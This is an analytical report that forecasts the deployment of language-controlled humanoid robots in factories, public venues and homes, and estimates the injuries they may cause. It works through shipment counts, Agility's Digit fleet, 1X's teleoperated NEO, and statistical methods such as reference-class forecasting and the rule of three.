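# Forecasting the deployment of language-controlled humanoid robots and the injuries they will cause

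## What is being forecast and how the estimate is built

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a head-like unit that carries cameras and other sensors. It stands on two legs, though some counts include robots on wheeled bases. Older humanoids mostly replayed motions that engineers had planned. Newer ones are language-controlled, which means that a person says or types an instruction and a large language model, or a model built on one, turns it into actions. Companies sell these robots to factories, warehouses and shops, and in small numbers to households. Forecasting how many will be in use by 2030 takes different evidence from forecasting how many people they will hurt.

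### The machine and its controls

For *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) worked with a study group of the engineering association IEEE and a database of more than 160 humanoid models. The average model in the database is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. One exception is NEO, a home robot from the company 1X. According to its product page, *NEO Home Robot*, it has a soft polymer body and weighs 30 kg, though its hands can move at 8 metres per second.

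A legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses the term "actively controlled stability" for machines that may become unstable without power. Cutting the power when something goes wrong is a basic practice in industrial safety. It leaves a bolted-down arm on its mount, but it can make a walking humanoid collapse. Prather and Keller warn that the falling robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

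Several programs, running at different speeds, connect the instruction to the motors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, an account by one humanoid maker of its own system, describes three layers:

- The top layer interprets the scene and the words and produces a series of goals, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it.
- The middle layer combines those goals with camera images, touch and joint positions, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second.
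- The bottom layer, the balance controller, runs 1,000 times a second and adjusts the whole body to reach those targets without falling. Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements. Figure uses the term for its whole system, while Google DeepMind uses it only for the part that moves the body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In DeepMind's system, a separate reasoning model talks to the user, plans the steps, sends each one to the vision-language-action model and checks progress. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, the humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps and put it in the bin.

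Each layer can fail in its own way. If the language model misinterprets a request, the robot may correctly carry out the wrong action, such as handing a hot pan to a child. An error in the arm movements can make the robot drop a knife or crush a finger, and a loss of balance can make it fall on someone. Where the language model runs also matters, because if it runs remotely, a lost connection could leave the robot moving but unable to process a spoken "stop". The Robot Report described NEO's movement model as running on the robot while a language model elsewhere handled voice commands, but 1X now advertises the language model as built in.

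For some tasks, a person takes over from the AI and controls the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. NEO's owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide it through a chore it has not learned. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators in virtual-reality headsets, and cites 1X's chief executive as saying that NEO cannot pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. An injury during a remote session still counts as a robot injury. But a good safety record earned mostly under human control is weak evidence of how the same robot will behave under AI control.

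### One equation for both forecasts

The size of the fleet depends on price, factory output, regulation and whether the robots are any use. The number of people hurt depends on all of that and also on how dangerous an hour of operation is. A single identity connects them:

**expected injuries = robots in use × hours per robot × injuries per robot-hour**

A robot-hour is one robot running for one hour. If 1,000 robots each run 4 hours a day, they accumulate 1,000 × 4 × 365 = 1.46 million robot-hours in a year. At one injury per 100,000 robot-hours, the expected number of injuries is 14.6 a year. The actual number will vary by chance alone and, if injuries occur independently, will fall between 8 and 22 in about 95% of years.

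NEO's battery lasts four hours on one charge, but the robot can run longer each day if it is recharged. 1X gives a quick-charge time of six minutes per hour of running, which would in principle allow almost 22 hours of use a day. A factory robot working two eight-hour shifts every day would run 5,840 hours a year, against 1,460 for the robot in the example, so at the same hourly danger it would cause four times as many injuries per robot-year. Injury rates per robot therefore mean little unless the hours of use are also given. Workplace statistics often use a third unit, injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is the working time of 100 full-time employees in a year. This unit counts people's hours, which can differ from robot-hours because a robot running alone in an empty house adds robot-hours without putting anyone at risk.

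Shipment figures can overstate the number of robots in use, because they count every robot delivered to a buyer, including those that go to laboratories, showrooms or storage. Homes and factories will also have different injury rates, since trained workers and young children behave differently around machines. It is better to calculate injuries separately for each setting and add the results than to apply one average rate to all robots.

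Errors in the factors multiply. If the fleet forecast could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction and the injury rate by a factor of 30, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 60 if the two errors are independent, because independent errors combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares. The errors are probably not quite independent, since a run of serious injuries would likely slow sales, and the most dangerous robots may therefore never be deployed in the largest numbers.

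### Grades of injury

Injuries need to be graded by severity as well as counted, because a total of 15 could mean 15 bruises or 15 amputations. Four grades are enough for the existing data.

| Grade | Meaning | Where a record is likely to exist |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A bruise, scrape or small cut that needs first aid at most | The maker's or employer's own log, if anywhere |
| Treated | A clinic or emergency department treats the person, who then goes home | Medical, insurance and workplace records |
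| Serious | Hospital admission, amputation or other lasting harm | Hospital records, often a report to a regulator |
| Fatal | Death | Death certificate, usually an investigation |

Suppose the 1.46 million robot-hours in the example produced 150 minor injuries, 15 treated ones and one serious one. That is about one minor injury per 10,000 hours, one treated injury per 100,000 and one serious injury per 1.5 million. A manufacturer could correctly quote the last figure, and a critic the first. Records are also more complete for more severe injuries. Few deaths go unrecorded, but they should be so rare that a small fleet gives almost no information about their rate. Hardly anyone records minor injuries, though they are common enough to measure.

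Manufacturers' specifications do not fill the gap. 1X lists a head injury criterion below 250 for NEO. This measure combines how sharply a blow accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts. The product page does not specify what collision the figure applies to, and the criterion does not measure the risk of other injuries, such as a crushed finger or a scald from a dropped kettle.

### Forecasting from a reference class

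Language-controlled humanoids have a short history, so a forecaster has to draw on the history of similar cases. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

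Forecasts based on plans tend to be especially optimistic. A building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong with deliveries, labour or the weather, and although each problem is unlikely, the chance of at least one may be large. If there are ten independent obstacles, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is only about 35%. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing obstacles, an approach now called the outside view. The set of comparable past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate.

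The outside view does not require throwing away what is known about the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving the expert's estimate towards the class average, and moving it further the less predictable the outcome is:

forecast = class average + c × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here c runs from 0, when the expert's impressions have no predictive value, to 1, when they predict perfectly. If comparable machines had averaged 100,000 sales by their fifth year, a company expected 1 million, and c for such expectations was 0.2, the forecast would be 280,000. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure but noted that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

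Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a routine for large projects: choosing a class of similar past projects, establishing the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project in that distribution. He retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's expert about comparable groups, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

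In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, roads cost on average 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and rail projects 44.7% more, while rail lines attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Accuracy did not improve over the decades his data covered. He blames optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which people competing for money deliberately inflate the benefits of their projects. Robot companies that publish sales targets while raising capital have much the same incentive to exaggerate.

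The method's weak point is the choice of reference class. A home humanoid is a powered household appliance, a robot, a machine that moves itself among people, and a heavy object that can fall over. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) formalizes the problem: if a case belongs to two classes, neither containing the other, and the outcome's frequency differs between them, the classes alone do not determine the probability of the outcome in that case. If one plausible class suggests a treated injury every 100,000 hours and another suggests one every 10 million, the expected yearly total for 1,000 robots is either 15 or 0.15.

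Narrowing the class does not solve this, because a class of very similar cases is usually too small to yield a reliable frequency. Flyvbjerg concedes that new technology makes the problem worse and that the outside view can miss outcomes outside all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that changing the quantity being forecast can partly solve the problem. Products with very different costs may be comparable in the percentage by which they exceeded their budgets. Similarly, it is hard to find a past product whose unit sales should match a humanoid's, but easy to find companies that announced production targets and check what fraction they delivered. For injuries, several classes can provide a range of estimates, and the forecast should include the full range.

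### What a record without injuries shows

For the more severe grades the humanoid record may contain no events at all, and zero is a poor estimate of a risk. Suppose each of n independent trials carries the same probability p of an injury. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

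(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death, on the condition that n > 30. With hours in place of trials, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the hours observed.

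A pilot that runs 10,000 robot-hours without a treated injury has therefore ruled out only rates above one per 3,333 hours. At that rate, the 1,000 robots in the example would injure 438 people a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a treated injury, or about 205 robots running four hours a day for a year. Showing that the rate of fatal injuries is below one per 100 million hours would take about 205,000 robots running on the same schedule without a death.

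The rule assumes that the risk of injury is similar from hour to hour and that someone would have noticed an injury. Software updates weaken the first assumption, because a robot may behave differently now than it did last year. The second depends on how carefully people checked for injuries. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical side effects, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long investigators looked for harm, and the same questions apply when a company says its robots have injured nobody.

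The upper limit can be far above the best estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) considered a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, that had caused no serious reactions in 167 people. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk, but the older agent was known to cause such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They started from that base rate, with wide uncertainty around it, and updated on the 167 cases without a reaction. This gave a best estimate of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. For robots, a reference class can supply the starting rate, and hours without an injury then lower the estimate. The estimate will depend heavily on the starting rate while there are few such hours.

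*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes that pessimism compounds when a calculation combines several rule-of-three limits. Similarly, multiplying the highest plausible injury rate by the highest plausible fleet size gives a total well above the 95% limit for the product. A sound estimate uses the full distribution of each factor, not just its upper limit.

### Which evidence bears on which factor

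Shipment counts and sales to households show the current size of the fleet. Comparing manufacturers' past targets with what they delivered indicates how far to discount their current targets. Falling costs and the spread of earlier household machines suggest how fast sales could grow. Battery life and working shifts put rough bounds on the hours each robot operates.

The injury rate has to come mostly from data on other machines, with industrial and warehouse robots used for workplaces and household products for homes. Autonomous vehicles help in estimating both deployment and the injury rate, because their rollout can be compared with their makers' promises and their crashes are measured against distance driven. Recorded humanoid incidents are the most direct evidence on the injury rate, but they are few and depend on who has to report them.

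Laboratory tests of language-controlled robots measure how often a robot fails a task or accepts a dangerous instruction. Estimating an injury rate from these results also requires knowing how often such situations arise per hour of ordinary use, how often the failure reaches a person, and how often the contact causes harm of a given severity. A robot that falls once in a thousand hours could kill a child, so it may be more dangerous than one that drops one cup in ten but never hurts anyone.

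## How many humanoid robots have been shipped and how many are working

Most counts of humanoid robots come from market research firms, and for the first half of 2026 the highest count is more than 50% higher than the lowest. The counts all show that numbers are rising fast and that Chinese companies make nearly all of the robots.

### The counts side by side

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. According to TechNode, Omdia's total included robots from three Chinese makers: 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTECH. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted about 16,000 installed that year, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) puts shipments at more than 18,000.

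Manufacturers shipped more humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 for the half-year, according to TechNode, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). An industry group, China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000 (Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026).

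Three of the counts for the first half of 2026 also give figures for the two largest makers. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, supplies the ones from IDC. Subtracting the two leaders from each total leaves everyone else:

| Count, first half of 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, via TechNode | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
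| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC, via Koetsier | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total of the three but the lowest figure for Unitree. It counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms. For 2025, Omdia and Counterpoint both attribute about 9,400 robots to AgiBot and Unitree together, so nearly all of the 3,000-robot difference between their totals comes from smaller companies. The leaders' figures are therefore uncertain by up to 40%, and the figures for everyone else by a factor of two or more.

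Estimates for a year can change even after it ends. In January, Omdia put Unitree's 2025 total at 4,200 robots, but by June Fortune (2026) was citing an Omdia figure of more than 5,000.

AgiBot's revenue suggests that customers paid for most of its robots. The company took in nearly 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million, in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Dividing that by Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 robots gives about $31,000 each, close to the average price of just under $30,000 in IDC's data. This is a rough check, because some of the revenue presumably came from services. AgiBot's own shipment figure is not independent evidence, because the company cites Counterpoint.

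### What goes into a count

Neither Counterpoint's nor IDC's public summary fully defines "humanoid", so some of the reasons the estimates differ have to be inferred. The counts probably depend in part on whether a firm includes robots with wheels. IDC has a category for wheeled humanoids and expects it to grow fastest. Counterpoint Research ranks Galbot third worldwide with more than 1,100 robots, and Galbot's S1 model has two arms on a wheeled base. A firm that counted only robots with legs would exclude such machines.

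Small models affect the totals more because they make up much of the volume. Counterpoint describes AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1 as the main models in a small-size segment that sells to entertainers, laboratories and data centres. Some newer models cost even less. The Chinese company Noetix sells Bumi for less than $1,600 and designed it for conversation and movement rather than chores or factory work. A firm's total could change by thousands depending on whether it counts machines like this as humanoid robots or as toys.

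Estimates also differ on robots that a company builds for its own use. Counterpoint Research gives Tesla nearly 5% of the 2025 total, or close to 800 robots, while Omdia puts Tesla at a few hundred or less. Tesla probably kept most of its Optimus robots in its own buildings, where one firm might count them as installed and another might not count them as shipped. The investment bank Morgan Stanley counts only external sales in its forecasts, according to an article on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). That excludes prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for internal use.

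Counterpoint apparently uses "installations" and "shipments" for the same series, so its figure of 16,000 installed robots is not evidence that 16,000 robots are in use. It reported that figure as installations in January. In August, it projected that shipments would rise 210% in 2026 to more than 50,000, which implies about 16,100 shipments in 2025 (50,000 ÷ 3.1).

### What the buyers use them for

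Counterpoint Research also splits shipments in the first half of 2026 by application. More than 60% went to two categories, entertainment and performance, and research and data production. In data production, operators guide robots through movements to create training data for AI models. About 19% went to service and guidance (including shop assistants and unstaffed pharmacies), 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. That leaves at most 3% for all other uses, including private homes.

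IDC's split is similar. Koetsier reports that about 69% of the shipments in IDC's data went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial applications at more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, while Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics categories add up to 37%. Both splits could be accurate if Smart Analytics Global counts as commercial many of the robots that Counterpoint puts under entertainment, research or data. These would have to make up another third of all shipments. That is plausible, because a company that rents out a dancing robot for a shop opening is using it commercially, and Counterpoint notes that AgiBot's X2 is popular in China's rental market for performances.

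*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports a third split, from HSBC analyst Helen Fang. She visited suppliers in China and estimated that about 50% of demand comes from factories, 30% from government and private programmes and 20% from exhibitions and demonstrations. Her factory share is almost three times Counterpoint's 18% for manufacturing and logistics combined. Part of the gap may come from factories that buy robots for testing or data collection, because Fang may classify those robots by customer and Counterpoint by activity. A split by activity is the better guide to how many robots do regular work.

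### Agility's fleet

The American company Agility has published more about its robots' work than most makers, partly because it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 5, 2026 and had to file accounts. Its robot, Digit, has birdlike legs and gripper hands, and mostly moves totes, the plastic bins used to carry goods in warehouses.

Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours through commitments at nine customer facilities. That is about 31 robot-years if a robot works one eight-hour shift on 260 days a year, or about 11 if it works two shifts every day. This is little experience compared with the tens of thousands of robots shipped, and few other makers have published their total operating hours.

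The figure also did not change over five months. *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger* (Demaitre, 2026) gave it in June, and *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) repeated it in November. Fifteen robots working eight hours every weekday would have added about 13,000 hours in that time, so either Agility stopped updating the number or the robots ran far fewer hours.

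Adding up the named customers gives a fleet of about that size:

- **GXO**, a logistics company, has three Digits, according to Agility's own slides from October.
- **Schaeffler**, which makes industrial parts, said in July that it had three in its American plants. Agility's slides say eight.
- **Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm** had contracted for seven and was deploying three of them in April.

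These numbers, which Nexithon Technologies compiled, add up to between 9 and 18 robots. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) estimates about 75 Digits worldwide, with a range of 40 to 150. New Market Pitch sells market reports and is a weak source, but the two estimates are compatible if most Digits are in testing, in short pilots or at Agility.

Agility's revenue suggests that the number of working robots is at the low end of the range. Its net sales were $1.8 million in 2025, according to its merger filing (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Nexithon Technologies reports that net sales were $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and that Agility sold no robots in that period. Agility plans to rent out the next version of Digit for about $8,500 a month. At that price, $174,362 would pay for 3.4 robots for six months.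 More could have been working, since older contracts may be cheaper and some pilots may be free, but hundreds seems implausible.

The best evidence of useful work comes from GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where Digit lifts totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes. The commercial agreement dates from June 2024, so if Digit reached 100,000 around the end of 2025, as Demaitre's account implies, the site's robots together averaged about 250 totes per weekday, or around 30 an hour over an eight-hour shift. Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". Neither company publishes how many hours the robots were on task, how many totes each one moved per hour or how often a person had to step in.

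Agility cites more than $300 million in orders for the next version of its Digit robot. According to GeekWire, these consist of a single three-year contract for 1,000 robots, which depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party and that Agility has built only about ten robots of that version. An estimate of robots at work in 2026 should exclude all 1,000.

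### Other factory and warehouse robots

Companies can sign agreements to deploy humanoids long before many of the robots are working. GXO described its June 2024 contract with Agility as the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoids (GXO, 2024). More than two years later, the site has three Digit robots. In October 2026, GXO announced that it would extend the arrangement to warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee from early 2027.

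In November GXO signed another agreement, with Apptronik, the maker of Apollo. It covers up to 1,000 robots over four years, but the companies will first run trials in 2027, and the rollout depends on productivity, safety and operating targets. The first deployment is due in late 2027, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids but expects to in a couple of years.

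The larger factory fleets are Chinese. UBTECH delivered roughly 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, with most of its customers in car and electronics manufacturing. Counterpoint Research also describes groups of AgiBot's G2 robots on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson, but does not say how many there are. Galbot said in March that it had successfully tested its robots on the battery maker CATL's lines. Shipment breakdowns count deliveries, production-line groups and tests alike as industrial use, though only some of these robots will be working every day.

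The little factory work that humanoid robots do tends to be narrow. In an eight-hour trial, a robot from the company PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. A robot can do this well without being able to handle anything unexpected. Industry executives interviewed for *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) said that the machines still struggle when a task requires intuition or a departure from programmed routines.

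### An estimate of working robots

Counterpoint's figures add up to about 54,000 humanoid robots shipped between January 2025 and September 2026. A robot counts as working here if it regularly does a useful task for its owner, which excludes robots that people mainly display, study or store.

The first step is to find how many robots went to places where they could work. In the first half of 2026, 18% of 22,000 robots, or about 4,000, went to manufacturing and logistics. If the share was the same in the third quarter, another 2,900 did. For 2025, IDC attributes more than 85% of deployments to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, which leaves at most 15% of Counterpoint's 16,000, or 2,400, for industry. The industrial total is then about 9,000. Service and guidance received 19% in the first half of 2026, and the same share in the third quarter would make about 7,000 over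 the three quarters. The actual number in service and guidance is probably higher, because shops, theme parks and public venues drove the third quarter's growth, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

The second step is to estimate the fraction of those robots in regular use, which is mostly a matter of judgement. Toyota was deploying three of its seven contracted Digits, and many Chinese factory robots are in pilots. A range from a quarter to three quarters seems wide enough.

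| Setting | Shipped, Jan 2025 to Sept 2026 | Working, at 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Factories and warehouses | about 9,000 | 2,300 to 6,900 |
| Service and guidance | about 7,000 | 1,800 to 5,300 |
| Both | about 16,000 | 4,100 to 12,200 |

Between about 8% and 23% of the robots shipped since the start of 2025 may be doing regular work. The one direct estimate from inside the industry fits better with the lower half of that range. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that about 20,000 humanoids had been installed worldwide in 2025, but that only the low thousands were actually working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies, which reported his remarks. Zhou is one supplier giving an impression, and his 20,000 is higher than any of the research firms' totals for 2025. He may also define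 work more strictly than the table, which counts a robot greeting customers in a shop as working.

### From shipments to exposure

The number of working robots helps in judging whether the technology is worth buying, but it is a poor measure of how many people the robots could hurt, because robots that do no useful work can also fall on people. A robot that performs in a theme park does no work in the sense used here, but it may spend nearly all of its running time within reach of strangers, many of them children.

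Many working robots operate away from people. Jonathan Hurst, Agility's co-founder, said that the next Digit "will be able to walk out of a fenced area or workcell", which implies that the current one generally stays inside. Hurst also said that upcoming versions would be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Most of Agility's 65,000 hours therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a Digit and a person work in the same space.

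Suppose a fenced warehouse robot runs 2,000 hours a year and a maintenance worker is within its reach for 20 of them. A rented robot that performs two hours a day on 150 days runs only 300 hours, but if spectators stand close for 200 of them, it creates ten times as much exposure. These figures are invented, but their order of magnitude is realistic, so the fastest-growing part of the market, in parks, shops and public venues, could add exposure faster than it adds robots. Renting strengthens the effect because one robot can appear before a new crowd every day.

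An injury estimate should therefore be based on different counts of robots in different settings. For factories and warehouses, it should use the number of working robots, because a robot in storage can't injure anyone. For entertainment and public places, it should include every robot that people regularly switch on near others, whether or not it does anything useful. Counterpoint does not publish separate figures for entertainment and research, so this second group could be from several thousand to perhaps 30,000 robots.

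Shipment counts also do not show how many robots have broken down, how many hours the rest run, or how much of that time a person controls them remotely. None of these counts separates language-controlled robots from the others. A Unitree G1 can perform a dance that engineers programmed in advance, and Agility's fleet software coordinates the handoff of totes at Flowery Branch without anyone telling Digit what to do. The number of humanoids that regularly act on spoken or typed instructions must therefore be smaller than the number in use.

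Most injuries in the next few years are likely to occur in China, unless robots elsewhere are much more dangerous or run for many more hours. Chinese customers received 77.9% of the humanoids in IDC's count for the first half of 2026, leaving about 5,500 for the rest of the world. American and European injury records will miss the injuries that occur in China.

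## Humanoid robots in private homes so far

Few households have a humanoid robot that does chores. 1X says customers reserved 10,000 units of its home robot, NEO, within five days of the launch in October 2025, but a year later NEO was still an upcoming product. Most humanoids in private homes are probably small Chinese models that people bought to program or play with.

### Orders for NEO

1X opened orders for NEO on October 28, 2025. Buyers could pay $20,000 for early access, with priority delivery in 2026, or subscribe for $499 a month and receive a robot at an unspecified later date. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that the subscription has a six-month minimum. The cheapest way to have a NEO at home therefore costs about $3,000, and subscription payments would reach the purchase price after about 40 months. 1X planned to send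 the first robots mainly to American homes and to expand to other countries from 2027.

The figure of 10,000 reservations comes from 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), which equates it with the company's entire production capacity for the following year. A reservation required a refundable $200 deposit, or 1% of the $20,000 purchase price. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described the preorder as partly a way to learn who wanted a NEO and where they lived. The reservations show interest, but nobody yet knows how many of these people will pay the rest.

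Some may hesitate over privacy, since 1X employees can see into the home while they operate the robot. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers on this question, in which 340 of 870 respondents called the idea awful and a breach of privacy. Another 409 were unsure about the data collection but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 48 were happy to let NEO train in their home. The respondents were self-selected and had not ordered a robot, so the poll is weak evidence about cancellations.

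### What the factory has made

In April 2026, 1X announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production. The company was working up to a capacity of 10,000 robots a year and aimed for more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, with more automation and a second plant in San Carlos. Both figures are production capacities, and 1X did not say how many robots it had finished.

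It did say that Hayward had made 17,000 motors, which allows a rough check. NEO has 75 degrees of freedom (independent movements): 44 in the hands, 14 in the arms, 12 in the legs and 5 in the neck and spine. If each has its own motor, 17,000 motors are enough for about 227 robots, or about 550 if the total excludes hand motors. Some motors presumably became spares or went to the laboratory where 1X deliberately wears parts out, so the number of finished robots was probably lower. Building 10,000 NEOs would take 310,000 to 750,000 motors, or 18 to 44 times as many as the factory had made by then.

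Some NEOs are meant for businesses rather than homes. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that in December 2025, 1X agreed with the private equity firm EQT to supply up to 10,000 NEOs between 2026 and 2030 to companies that EQT owns. Future production figures for NEO will therefore overstate the number in households unless 1X reports home and business robots separately.

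### Whether any customer has one

Børnich told customers in April that some would get their robot in 2026 and others later. At the time, 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing NEO at home. The Next Web also reported that the Hayward robots would go to internal testing and research before any were delivered to customers. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) predicted that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year.

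Some headlines announced the arrival of humanoids in homes too early. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) announced that humanoids had finally come to people's flats, with one awkward catch, the human operator. The article itself described a robot that people could order, with first deliveries scheduled for 2026. On November 3, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and noted Børnich's promise to get it into homes that year. Some 1X employees did have a NEO head without a body, rejected as a factory defect, which they used to control televisions and other devices at home.

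Therefore, probably no paying household had a NEO in early November, and it is unclear whether any received one in the following month. Someone who had paid $20,000 for one of the first home humanoids would probably post a video of it, so the lack of known deliveries suggests there were few or none. But a few deliveries to customers who had agreed not to discuss them would be easy to miss. People outside the company may also have lived with earlier versions, because 1X describes a private early-access programme in 2025 that was gradually admitting members of the public.

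### How a remote expert does a chore

NEO arrives with what 1X calls basic autonomy. From the first day, it should be able to open the door to guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. 1X calls its remote sessions for other chores Scheduled Expert Mode. Accounts by Компьютерра and by BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* together give the sequence:

1. The owner chooses a chore and a time in the app.
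2. At that time, an employee at 1X's headquarters in California connects to the robot, and a ring on its head lights up to show that someone is there.
3. The employee sees through the robot's cameras, hears through its microphones and uses its arms and hands to do the work.
4. 1X uses the session as a training example, so that the AI may later manage the same chore alone.

Owners can limit this in several ways. An operator can connect only with permission and at the agreed time. Owners can declare rooms off limits, and 1X can blur people in the video. Owners can also refuse to let 1X use their data for training. But according to Road to VR, Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that anyone buying NEO in 2026 was accepting a "social contract", because 1X could not improve the product without customers' data.

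These controls protect privacy more than they prevent injuries. A ban on entering the bedroom doesn't protect a toddler in the kitchen while an operator uses the robot to unload knives. Blurring could make accidents more likely if it hides a child's fingers from the operator.

Distance also adds a delay. Suppose the connection adds 0.2 seconds to the operator's own reaction time. In those 0.2 seconds, NEO would cover 28 cm at its walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, and a hand moving at its top speed of 8 metres per second would travel 1.6 metres. The robot therefore has to detect a collision and stop by itself, even when a person is in control. 1X says NEO's onboard computer handles safety-critical functions without relying on the cloud.

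Owners can also pilot the robot from anywhere, using the app and a virtual-reality device. They will have less practice than 1X's operators, and some may try it while other people are at home. An injury report involving NEO would need to record whether the AI, a 1X employee or the owner was in control.

### What reviewers saw

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO before the launch. It loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the refrigerator, but a 1X operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. According to Компьютерра, hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork saw the robot fail to pick an object up from the floor, and a person had to finish its tasks.

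NEO also lost its balance in the Hard Fork test, and Stern wrote that it "nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher" in hers, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). NEO weighs 30 kg, about half as much as its competitors according to Компьютерра, which should make a fall less dangerous. But 1X rates it to carry another 25 kg, so a fully loaded NEO would fall with a combined weight of 55 kg, and the load may not be soft like NEO's covering.

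1X chose to have an operator do these few chores, and the version of the robot used is now more than a year old, so they cannot show how often NEO would succeed alone today. 1X has since introduced a new AI model, which it says lets the robot act in countless situations, and new hands with a sense of touch. Independent writers were still cautious in mid-2026. Notebookcheck noted in May that 1X had not specified which functions would work without a person at launch, and in July Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

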